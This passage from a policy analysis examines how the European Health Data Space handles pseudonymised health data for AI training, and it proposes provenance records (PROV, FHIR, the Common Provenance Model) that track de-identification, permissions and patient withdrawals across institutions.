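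The company in Lyon would probably ask for pseudonymised scans, because it wants to link a scan from 2027 to a cancer diagnosis in 2029 and may need to add later results. A developer who needed only scans labelled "nodule" or "no nodule" would have a weaker case for pseudonymised data. The Regulation does not define how much detail a scan can contain and still be anonymous, so access bodies use the GDPR's definition of personal data.

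Either the hospital or the access body may de-identify the data or hire a contractor to do it, and they should do it as early as possible, according to recital 72, part of the Regulation's explanatory introduction. But only the access body or a trusted third party may hold the key that links codes to patients. If the hospital assigns the codes, it would presumably have to hand over the key and keep no copy, though it would still have the original scans.

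The key makes it possible to warn a patient, which could not be done with fully anonymised scans. If the engineers notice what looks like a missed tumour, they must tell the access body, which tells the hospital. Subject to national law, the hospital then informs the patient or the patient's doctor, unless the patient has asked not to know.

Article 74 also settles who is the controller at each stage, which caused confusion over Foresight. The hospital is the controller when it hands over the data, the access body when it prepares them, and the company when it uses them in the secure research environment. The SRB judgment, which came seven months after lawmakers signed the Regulation, suggested that coded data may not be personal for a company without the key. The company would struggle to use that argument to avoid its EHDS duties, because the Regulation makes the user a controller of pseudonymised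 data.

### What the guidelines and implementing acts settle

The detailed rules come from binding implementing acts adopted by the Commission and non-binding guidelines written by TEHDAS2, an EU-funded project in which national organisations work together.

| Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| European Health Data Space Board | Implementing act adopted on 7 April 2026 |
| Dataset descriptions | Implementing act adopted on 18 September 2026 |
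| Cross-border network and tool for sharing sanctions | Draft published on 1 September 2026 for four weeks of comments |
| Forms for applications and permits, security requirements, and the quality label | Implementing acts due by 26 March 2027 |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/771* (2026) set up the Board, in which member states will coordinate how they apply the Regulation. The September act, reproduced in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2098* (2026), requires every holder to describe its datasets in a common format called HealthDCAT-AP, so a computer can search descriptions from Porto and Turku in the same way. The draft on the cross-border network, summarised in Europalov's *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026), includes the tool through which access bodies will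 learn of each other's sanctions.

The European Commission health department's *Frequently Asked Questions on the European Health Data Space* (DG SANTE, 2026) lists nine key implementing acts due by March 2027. None is mainly about de-identification, though the one on secure environments may touch on it. Under Recital 65, the Commission should set out a unified procedure "when relevant", but no deadline applies.

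The main guidance on de-identification is TEHDAS2's *D7.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on data minimisation, pseudonymisation, anonymisation* (2026), which the project accepted in March. It gives access bodies a common method for deciding how much data to provide and how to alter it. In its announcement, TEHDAS2 expected the method to make decisions more uniform across countries, but acknowledged that countries still needed to harmonise their privacy criteria, so two access bodies could follow the same steps and accept different levels of risk.

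Suppose the Portuguese access body groups ages into five-year bands, the Austrian one keeps exact ages but shifts dates, and the Finnish one keeps only the month of each scan. Each choice could be defended, but the company would have as much trouble combining the data as a developer would today. It may best protect itself through its application, which must describe the format it wants. If it asks all three bodies for exact ages and the interval between scan and diagnosis, they will at least be considering the same request.

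The data quality and utility label may not show such differences. Holders must label datasets collected and processed with public funding and may label others. Article 78 requires the label to cover documentation, technical quality, quality management, coverage, speed of access, and whether the holder has merged or linked the data. A poor label does not exempt a dataset from sharing, and an access body can revoke an inaccurate label. The EU-funded project QUANTUM is developing the label's criteria.

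De-identification is not on that list. A hospital could mention shifted dates in its documentation, but the label describes the dataset the hospital holds, and the access body may alter the data after issuing a permit. The label on the Porto scans might therefore be correct but contain no information about the ages and dates in the files the company receives. The Commission could partly fix this by using its power to add elements to the label.

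### Room for national rules

Countries may still add rules of their own. Article 51(4) lets them set stricter measures for genetic and other molecular data, and for data from wellness apps and biobanks. For other data, recital 52 rules out extra conditions such as requiring patients' consent. So Finland could not require consent for ordinary scans in Turku's archive, but it could set stricter conditions for copies of the same scans in a biobank.

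This is still a clear improvement on the GDPR alone, which lets countries add their own conditions for all health data. Countries must tell the Commission about their stricter measures, and the Commission will evaluate their use by March 2033. National ethics rules are harder to predict, because Article 54 forbids any use that conflicts with them. An ethics committee in Graz could object to a project that the other two countries accept.

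### Patients who opt out

Article 71 gives everyone the right to opt out of secondary use at any time, without stating a reason, and to opt back in later. Each country designs its own opt-out procedure, and TEHDAS2 has published a guideline on it, according to EP PerMed, a European research partnership on personalised medicine.

The right to opt out does not affect permits that an access body has already issued. If the company gets a ten-year permit in March 2030 and a patient in Porto opts out in April, the company may use that patient's scans until 2040. The access body can extend a permit once, by up to ten more years, and Article 71 makes no exception for patients who have opted out in the meantime. The Regulation also does not require developers to retrain a model without the data of someone who opts out.

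Hospitals do not have to collect extra information just to identify someone who has opted out. A research dataset may therefore still include that person's data if its holder has destroyed the key linking records to patients. This is reasonable where re-identifying patients would create a greater risk than leaving their data in, but countries should explain it before asking people to choose whether to opt out.

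Researchers worry that opt-outs will make the data less representative. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 patients in a dataset belong to an ethnic minority. If 20% of the minority and 3% of the others opt out, the minority's share falls from 10% to about 8.4%. Countries can allow public bodies, or organisations working for them, to use opted-out patients' data for important research when no other source is adequate. A company training a commercial model would not normally qualify, so it would need to check which groups are underrepresented because of opt-outs.

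### Delays and the work for hospitals

Access bodies need enough staff to meet the deadlines. The Regulation requires countries to fund these bodies and lets the bodies charge fees, but it sets no fine for late decisions. In N3C, a hospital's silence counts as approval, but a missed deadline under the Regulation does not. The Regulation's rule protects patients, but waiting applicants can do little except complain or go to court.

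Countries can reduce their access bodies' work by naming "trusted" data holders, such as large hospitals with their own secure research environments, to assess applications and propose decisions (Article 72). The holder has two months and the access body another two. The total of four months is one more than the ordinary limit, so the procedure may not save applicants time. It also covers only requests for data held by a trusted holder, so it would not obviously help with a request to three countries.

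National preparation was still incomplete in 2026. TEHDAS2's *D6.1 Guideline for health data holders* (2026) explains to hospitals how to make data available. In recommendations published with it, TEHDAS2 asks countries to clarify early who is responsible for what, how opt-outs will work and how holders should prepare data. Hospitals cannot buy software or train staff for de-identification until they know whether they or the access body will do it. Seven more draft guidelines were open for comment until 28 June 2026 (Becaris Publishing, 2026).

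Hospitals will also have to describe their datasets, keep the descriptions up to date, document their labels and deliver data on time. The burden may be greatest for small hospitals with no research department. CPME (2025), which represents European doctors, rated the clarity of the draft guideline on de-identification as 3 ("high") for lawyers but 1 ("very low") for doctors. It also asked TEHDAS2 to discuss the possible effects of the Digital Omnibus.

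Supporters of the Regulation can reply that users' fees may cover a hospital's costs of preparing data, and that a country can let a specialised organisation carry out the duties of certain data holders. Fees cover work on a particular request more readily than the ongoing cost of maintaining descriptions of datasets that nobody has requested. National governments will probably have to pay for much of this maintenance.

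### After the model leaves

When the company in Lyon asks to download its model, the access bodies must decide whether the weights contain personal data. TMF, a German medical research association, reports that under TEHDAS2's guideline for data users, only anonymised results may leave the secure environment. As with Foresight, reviewers could not check the weights just by reading them. If the three countries use separate environments, three teams might examine the same weights and disagree.

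Separate environments also complicate training. TEHDAS2's *D7.4 Technical, functional and security specifications of Secure Processing Environments* (2026) covers federated computing, but the project distinguishes what the Regulation requires of a single environment from the connected system it hopes to see later. Until that system exists, the company may have to either persuade the access bodies to use the Commission's environment or train a separate model in each country.

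Once the model weights leave the secure processing environment, the access bodies have much less control. Under Article 54, data obtained under a permit must not be used for insurance decisions. But an insurer that later bought the finished model would hold no permit and receive no patient data, so the prohibition might not apply to it. Developers must publish their results within 18 months of finishing the work, which helps outsiders see what they made but does not restrict who uses it.

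An access body could address this in advance, because Article 68 lets it add specific conditions to a permit. It could forbid the company to license the model for any use listed in Article 54 and require the company to put the same restriction in its customer contracts. These conditions would be hard to enforce after the permit expired, because there would be nothing left to revoke. The body could still exclude the company from data access for up to five years, but that would deter only a company that wanted more data.

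## What a shared provenance record would have to show

When health data circulate without a provenance record, people can alter and repost them without giving the source or licence. In *Copycats*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024) counted copies of the ISIC archive, a public set of skin images that developers use to train models to recognise melanoma. The original datasets take up 38 GB. By May 2024, Kaggle, a website where anyone can upload data, held 640 related datasets totalling 2.35 TB, about 60 times as much. Some uploaders had cropped the images or added outlines of the lesions. Several popular copies, with about 13,000 downloads, gave no original source or licence.

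A developer who picks such a copy can't tell whether its licence allows commercial use, which varies among the original ISIC datasets. If the copy has also lost its patient codes, images of one patient can end up in both the training data and the test data, and the model may score well by recognising the patient. Even in their original form, only six of the ten most cited medical image datasets clearly gave a patient code for each case.

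Documentation forms alone do not ensure clear provenance. Kaggle scores each dataset on how well its uploader has described it, and a dataset can score 100% with a provenance entry as vague as "uses internet sources". Another upload is titled "ACDC lung" but contains heart images, because two unrelated datasets share the abbreviation ACDC.

In 2020, as researchers hurried to train models that recognise COVID-19 on chest scans, people combined small public datasets into larger ones under new names. A 2021 review led by Michael Roberts at the University of Cambridge examined 62 studies of such models and found none of the models fit for clinical use. One reason was these merged sets, which the reviewers called "Frankenstein datasets". A team could train on one and test on another without realising that both contained the same images. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a later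 review, describes how a model can learn to tell hospitals apart if all the COVID-19 images come from one and all the healthy ones from another.

Newer audits have found the same faults. *Dataset Collections* (2026) examined 565,000 3D scans from 1,034 public datasets and found at least 118,000 duplicate pairs; the matching software misses some copies. The number of duplicated scans may be much smaller, since ten copies of one scan make 45 pairs.

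*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) found that 569 of the 1,600 test images (35.6%) in a public collection of brain scans had a near-duplicate in the training data. The researchers traced 305 test images to an original source with patient codes, and 296 of these came from patients who also appeared in training. After they removed every duplicate and shared patient they could identify, 773 test images remained.

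This history is hard to reconstruct afterwards. When the same researchers first grouped images by similarity alone, the software wrongly chained 1,500 of them into one group. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), an audit of the same family of brain scans, could match only 12.6% of test images to an original with patient codes. Two of the sources merged into the collection had no patient codes, so nobody can tell how many patients overlap there. The audit also found that existing notes on where the images came from were enough to predict which collections contained others.

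### Entities, activities and agents

W3C PROV, the general model for provenance records published by the web standards body in 2013, describes the history of anything in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing at a particular moment, such as a file. An activity is something that uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility. Suppose hospital A de-identifies a chest scan:

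- The original scan is an entity.
- De-identification is an activity, which used the original scan.
- The coded scan is a second entity, which the activity generated.
- The member of staff who ran the software is an agent, who acted on behalf of hospital A, another agent.

If the hospital later repeats the work with a newer tool, the result is a third entity. Someone who receives a file can therefore follow the links back to the version and the activity that produced it.

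PROV does not specify how much detail to record. One hospital might describe de-identification as a single activity, another as six, and a third might leave out the tool's version, yet all three records would be valid. *Provenance Data Management in Health Information Systems* (Sembay, de Macedo and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 17 studies and found that the PROV family was the most common choice. But *Lightweight Distributed Provenance Model for Complex Real–world Environments* (Wittner, Mascia and colleagues, 2022) warns that institutions that adopt PROV separately often produce incomplete and incompatible records.

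Hospitals may already have software that can carry such records. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard for exchanging health data between computer systems, divides records into "resources", such as a patient, a prescription or a laboratory result. Its Provenance resource follows PROV and can accompany any other resource. It has fields for the record it describes (the target), the agents, the activity, the source entities, the policy that allowed the activity, and a digital signature. Audit logs have a separate resource, AuditEvent.

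Most of the Provenance fields are optional, so two hospitals that both use the resource may still fill in different parts of it. Scans usually travel in another format, DICOM, and researchers often receive plain tables. Each conversion would have to preserve the provenance record, which would otherwise be lost when the data left the hospital.

### A prototype in Grampian

The Grampian Data Safe Haven is a secure research environment for health data from the Aberdeen area of north-east Scotland. O'Sullivan, Markovic and colleagues built a prototype there that writes PROV records while analysts prepare data (*Semi-automated data provenance tracking for transparent data production and linkage*, 2025).

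Researchers might ask the safe haven for the hospital admissions and prescriptions of people aged 18 to 50 with a lung disease. They may not see identifiable records, so analysts write the queries, remove the identifiers and link the tables. The researchers then have to trust the result. The safe haven had kept only partial records of these steps, some of them in spreadsheets that analysts filled in by hand. The prototype works as follows:

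1. The researcher chooses datasets, variables and limits, such as a range of dates, on a web form. The form saves the request in a format that software can read.
2. Analysts move files through folders for import, export, checking, sign-off and release. When a new file appears, a script adds the file and the activity to the record, with the time and the analyst responsible.
3. The script works out the source database from the file's name. It also calculates the number of rows, the lowest and highest value of each variable, and a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file.
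4. A viewer displays the record and runs checks. For example, a file's hash must be the same before and after release, and a released file must not contain variables that the researcher did not request.

In one example the last check failed, because the linking process had added a study number that researchers had not asked for.

Seven people tried the viewer while describing what they were doing, then answered an anonymous questionnaire. They could do the tasks, and all said they would use the viewer. Three struggled to find the check results on the main screen, and three misunderstood what some checks meant. One strongly disagreed that the viewer was relevant to their job, although O'Sullivan and colleagues suspect that this person misread the question.

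The test shows that people can use the viewer. It gives little evidence for the team's conclusion that the tool would reduce errors, because nobody planted mistakes in the data or compared the tool with the old spreadsheets. The safe haven's own team also helped with the evaluation.

The prototype had four gaps. Staff signed off files in separate software outside the secure environment, so someone had to enter those decisions by hand. Steps that created no file left no trace until the team reorganised its folders. The prototype covered only the University of Aberdeen's platform, although analysts extract the records and replace identifiers for the first time on the NHS network. Finally, it did not track the results that researchers take out, the stage where UK Biobank's controls failed. O'Sullivan and colleagues want to add this stage in future work.

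### A chain of records across institutions

The Grampian prototype covers part of the work at one safe haven, but an AI model may depend on data from many institutions that will not open their internal records to each other. Wittner and colleagues' Common Provenance Model lets each institution keep the details private and share only enough for others to follow the provenance chain.

The example is a model that finds tumours in images of prostate tissue. A hospital takes the biopsy, a pathology department makes and scans the slides, a biobank stores the samples, and data scientists then prepare the images, train the model and test it. The institution responsible for each step writes a two-part record. One part holds the details, which may include personal data. The other, the "backbone", lists only what came in, what went out, which outputs came from which inputs, and where to find the neighbouring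 records.

The links between institutions are called connectors. When the pathology department sends images to the data scientists, each enters the same identifier for the images and the address of the other's record. To trace the model back to the biopsy, software starts with the output, looks up its inputs in the backbone, follows the connector to the previous institution and repeats the process, without needing access to anyone's details.

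The receiver keeps separate records of the images as sent and as received. A tissue sample can deteriorate on a long journey, so it may differ on arrival. For a file, a different hash would show that something had changed on the way.

If one institution keeps no records, a "jump connector" can link the institutions on either side of it. Each sender then has to pass on the addresses of earlier records as well as its own. Links from the original data to later uses are harder, because an institution that uses the data years later has to notify the original provider. The hospital needs these links to find every later use when a patient withdraws.

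Each record is a fixed snapshot that the institution can sign. To correct it, the institution adds a new version and keeps the old one, so nobody can change the history unnoticed after a leak.

A chain of provenance records can be useful even to someone who cannot open the detailed records. In 2020, The Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine retracted COVID-19 papers that relied on a hospital database from the company Surgisphere, after the company refused to let independent auditors see the data. With a chain of records, a reviewer could have checked whether the hospitals had any record of supplying data. A missing record would have been a clear warning, although finding one would not have proved the data sound.

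The team generated records automatically for the computing steps but created those for the clinic and biobank steps by hand, so the work hospital staff would have to do remains largely untested.

The Common Provenance Model forms the basis of ISO 23494, a series of international standards on provenance in biotechnology. *Toward a common standard for data and specimen provenance in life sciences* describes six planned parts, including ones on general requirements, the model itself, biological material (with consent and terms of access), instruments that generate data, and computation. Hospitals would probably still have to agree on fields for clinical notes and access decisions.

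Some tools for applying the model exist. *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (2023) explains how to package data with their part of the chain. The Grampian prototype also uses RO-Crate as its packaging format, so its records should be easier to add to a chain.

### A scan, a note and one model

None of these projects provides a complete list of fields for health data that several institutions share. Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency-First Medical Language Models*, come close with a minimum set of fields for each stage, from extracting the data to releasing the model. For de-identification, they ask for the method's version, the patterns it looks for, the share of the output that people reviewed, and a hash of the result. They demonstrated the scheme on 498,000 artificial notes, so they did not have to get real hospitals to cooperate. Their list has no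 separate entries for transfers between institutions, access decisions or withdrawals.

The invented record below includes them. A woman has a chest scan at hospital A on 12 May 2025. On 16 June she visits hospital B, where a doctor writes in a note that a biopsy has confirmed lung cancer. A university merges the two hospitals' data, and a company trains a model on the merged set to detect lung cancer on scans, using the diagnosis in the note as the correct answer for her scan.

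The last column shows what supports each entry. "Measured" means software recorded the fact while doing the work. "Signed" means a named party digitally signed a statement, which may still be wrong. "Declared" means somebody typed it in and nothing else supports it.

| Field | Hospital A's scan | Hospital B's note | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and version | Picture archive, export 3, with hash | Records system, extract 7, with hash | Measured |
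| Permission, purpose and expiry | Any cancer research, companies included, until 31 December 2028 | Lung cancer research, companies included, until 30 June 2028 | Signed by each hospital |
| De-identification rule | Dates moved by up to 30 days, one shift per patient | Real dates kept; names replaced | Declared |
| Tool and settings | Header tool 4.2, settings file 11 | Text tool 2.0, settings file 5 | Measured |
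| Result of manual check | 4 identifiers left in 500 files | 9 names left in 300 notes | Signed by the checkers |
| Transfer to the university | 2 February 2026, hash unchanged | 3 February 2026, hash unchanged | Measured at both ends |
| Merging | Matched to B's note, method 3 | Matched to A's scan, method 3 | Measured |
| Access decision | Company account 318 permitted under A's policy, version 12 | Company account 318 permitted under B's policy, version 4 | Measured |
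| Dataset version used in training | Version 5, training run 22, model 1.0 | Version 5, training run 22, model 1.0 | Measured |
| Withdrawal | None | Patient withdrew on 9 September 2026 | Signed by hospital B |
| Deletion | Company reports deleting version 5 | Company reports deleting version 5 | Declared |

The university can work out from the second row that the joint permission covers only lung cancer research and ends on 30 June 2028, the earlier of the two dates. Neither hospital has stated whether the company may keep using the finished model after that date, or for what purposes. A good record would have a separate field for this, because the model will probably outlast the permission to train it.

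The third row matters because shifted dates can distort the gaps between hospitals' records, as in N3C. Here the true gap between scan and note is 35 days, but the merged data could show anything from 5 to 65. A developer who can see the rule will know not to train the model to predict how soon a diagnosis follows a scan. The rule is only a declaration, but someone could check it against the settings file in the next row, which the tool itself recorded.

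When the patient withdraws from hospital B, staff there look up her code in a list that never leaves the hospital, then follow the chain from the note to dataset version 5, training run 22 and model 1.0. The university leaves the note out of version 6. The record must also show that model 1.0 still reflects the note until the company retrains it.

Her scan from hospital A is still in the dataset because she withdrew only from hospital B. The merging step shows the university that the scan and the note belong to the same person, but the hospitals have to decide whether a withdrawal from one should apply to the other. They should decide this before they merge anything, and tell patients what they decided.

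### Testing the record on the earlier cases

The same record would have helped in each of the earlier cases, though it would have left gaps in most of them.

- If Mrs Hale's two Vermont hospitals had shared their records, the second could have seen how the first had grouped ages and areas before it published a file that gave her away.
- In N3C, the record would have shown whether a hospital shifted dates by patient, by stay or all together, but it could not have restored the true gap between two hospitals' dates.
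- At UK Biobank, the record would have listed each exported file, with its number of rows, and each old copy that nobody had confirmed deleting, but it would not have identified someone using a colleague's account.
- For Foresight, the record would have put a permission limited to COVID-19 research beside a training run on every kind of medical event, but people would still have had to decide whether the run fell within the permission.
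- In the BloodCounts! example, the record would have shown which rounds used a hospital's data after its approval expired, but not that somebody had entered the wrong expiry date.
- Under the European Health Data Space, the record would have shown the Lyon company how each access body had altered its scans, which the quality label omits, but it would not have followed the model to an insurer that bought it later.

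### The EU AI Act and an American prototype

EU law will require developers to produce part of this record. The AI Act of 2024 sets data rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Under Article 10, the developer's data management must cover how the data were collected, where they came from and, for personal data, why they were originally collected. The developer must also track steps such as labelling, cleaning and merging, and look for biases and gaps. The technical documentation must describe the training datasets and their provenance, and the developer must keep it for ten years after the product goes on sale.

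These rules were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, so a research model may need no such documentation until someone wants to turn it into a product.

The United States has no equivalent law, but the Department of Health and Human Services commissioned a prototype framework. *Prototype Governance Framework for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets* (Ryan, Leaphart and colleagues, 2026) describes how a public store of de-identified training data could work. It carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the department's official position.

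| | EU AI Act | US prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to answer | The company selling a high-risk system | The institution contributing a dataset, and the repository |
| Legal force | Binding, with fines | None |
| Origin | Source, and original purpose if the data are personal | Data dictionary and version history |
| De-identification | Not a separate item | Method, and a statistical estimate of the remaining risk |
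| Patients' permission | Not a separate item; the GDPR applies | How patients consented and what the institution told them |
| Use of the data | No general log of access to training data | Access logs; time-limited agreements for sensitive data |
| Link to the finished model | Yes | No |

The American prototype collects detailed information about a dataset when it enters the repository, while the AI Act requires information about the data behind a product when a company wants to sell it. Neither alone would link a dataset to the products built from it, so the patient in the worked example could not have followed her note from hospital B to model 1.0. The developer's documentation under the AI Act also goes mainly to regulators and the bodies that assess products, not to the hospitals that supplied the data.

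Many American hospitals would have to answer the question about consent by writing that they had not asked patients, because HIPAA does not require consent for sharing de-identified data. That would be useful for the public to know, but disclosing it might deter hospitals from contributing. Under the prototype's proposal, users could also download low-risk data without a data use agreement, in which case the repository's logs would end at the download, as UK Biobank's did.

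### Records that identify patients

A detailed provenance record can reveal what de-identification removed. If an entry shows that hospital B sent one note about Whipple's disease on 3 February, a reader who knows the town may be able to guess whose it was. Summary figures can also identify patients. The Grampian prototype sensibly stores statistics instead of patients' rows, but the lowest and highest values in a column may each belong to one person. A maximum age of 104 could identify someone almost as well as a name. The prototype highlights small numbers for analysts, and it should probably group extreme values too.

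Hashes need similar care because a hash of a short identifier is easy to reverse, although nobody can work out a long scan file from its hash. An NHS number has ten digits, but the last is calculated from the other nine, so there are at most a billion possible numbers. An ordinary graphics card could hash them all within seconds and find the one that matches. Hospitals can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the hash calculation.

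Sharing less gives better protection. In the worked record, hospital B keeps the list of patients' codes, and the other institutions see only the file's hash, its permission and how it was treated. The Common Provenance Model similarly lets outsiders follow the backbone without opening the details. Hospitals could also report withdrawals in monthly batches, so that one day's entry does not point to one patient. Provenance records would still need their own access control and a log of who reads them.

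### Accounts, people and false statements

As in the UK Biobank case, the "measured" entry for account 318 identifies only the account, so the record should name the account and not the person using it.

However, accountability does not always require the person's name. Both PROV and FHIR can show that one agent acted on behalf of another, so the record can link account 318 to the company that signed the data use agreement. The company then has to answer for whatever was done with the account, and has a reason to find out who used it. The company chose its staff and gave out the accounts, and the hospital that supplied the data has no better way to find out who used them, though this will seem harsh to a company deceived by one dishonest employee.

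False declarations are harder to handle. A hospital can sign a declaration that contains an honest mistake, and a company can report deleting data that it has kept. Where possible, the designers of the record should replace declarations with measurements. For example, the de-identification tool can log its own version and settings. Where that is impossible, other evidence can expose some errors. When researchers checked for shifted dates on the TriNetX network, they found that the network's own notes often conflicted with the patterns in the data.

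Spot checks can also catch false reports of deletion. If 5% of the institutions that reported deleting a dataset still have a copy, an auditor who inspects 60 of them at random has about a 95% chance of including at least one that does (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The chance of catching one is lower, because the auditor might miss a copy on a private laptop. A signed false statement is still more useful than no statement, because the hospital can identify who made it and has grounds to end the agreement.

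Even a complete set of measurements would not show that the original data were genuine. Somebody could invent a thousand scans, and software would hash and transfer them without error. To uncover the fabrication, someone would have to check with the hospital named as the source.

### Who would pay

Hospitals would do much of the work of keeping a shared provenance record, while developers and later users would get much of the benefit. Sembay and colleagues found that health institutions often lack the technical infrastructure for provenance, struggle to connect their systems and have staff who are unprepared for the work. A small hospital that already finds it hard to describe its datasets for the European Health Data Space is unlikely to welcome more documentation.

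Automation can reduce the burden. In Grampian, scripts wrote most of the record, and the team built the prototype in nine months. But the safe haven had to replace its request forms and reorganise its folders, and any other institution would have to adapt the code to its own systems. The evaluation tested whether people could use the tool but did not estimate the cost of running it for ten years. The only guidance on such costs from the American prototype is that the organisation hosting the data should consider documenting them, which would at least help others plan.

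Hospitals could start by recording the source and its hash, the permission, the de-identification rule and the settings of the de-identification tool. A hospital knows these when it prepares the data and may not be able to reconstruct them later. The university that merges the data and the company that trains the model can record the remaining steps on their own computers. It seems fair for the developer's fee to cover the cost of the hospital's share of the record-keeping, just as it may cover preparing the data.

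A hospital without suitable software could send a signed page with each dataset and let the university enter the details. Those fields would count as signed instead of measured, and a developer could decide whether that was good enough for its model.
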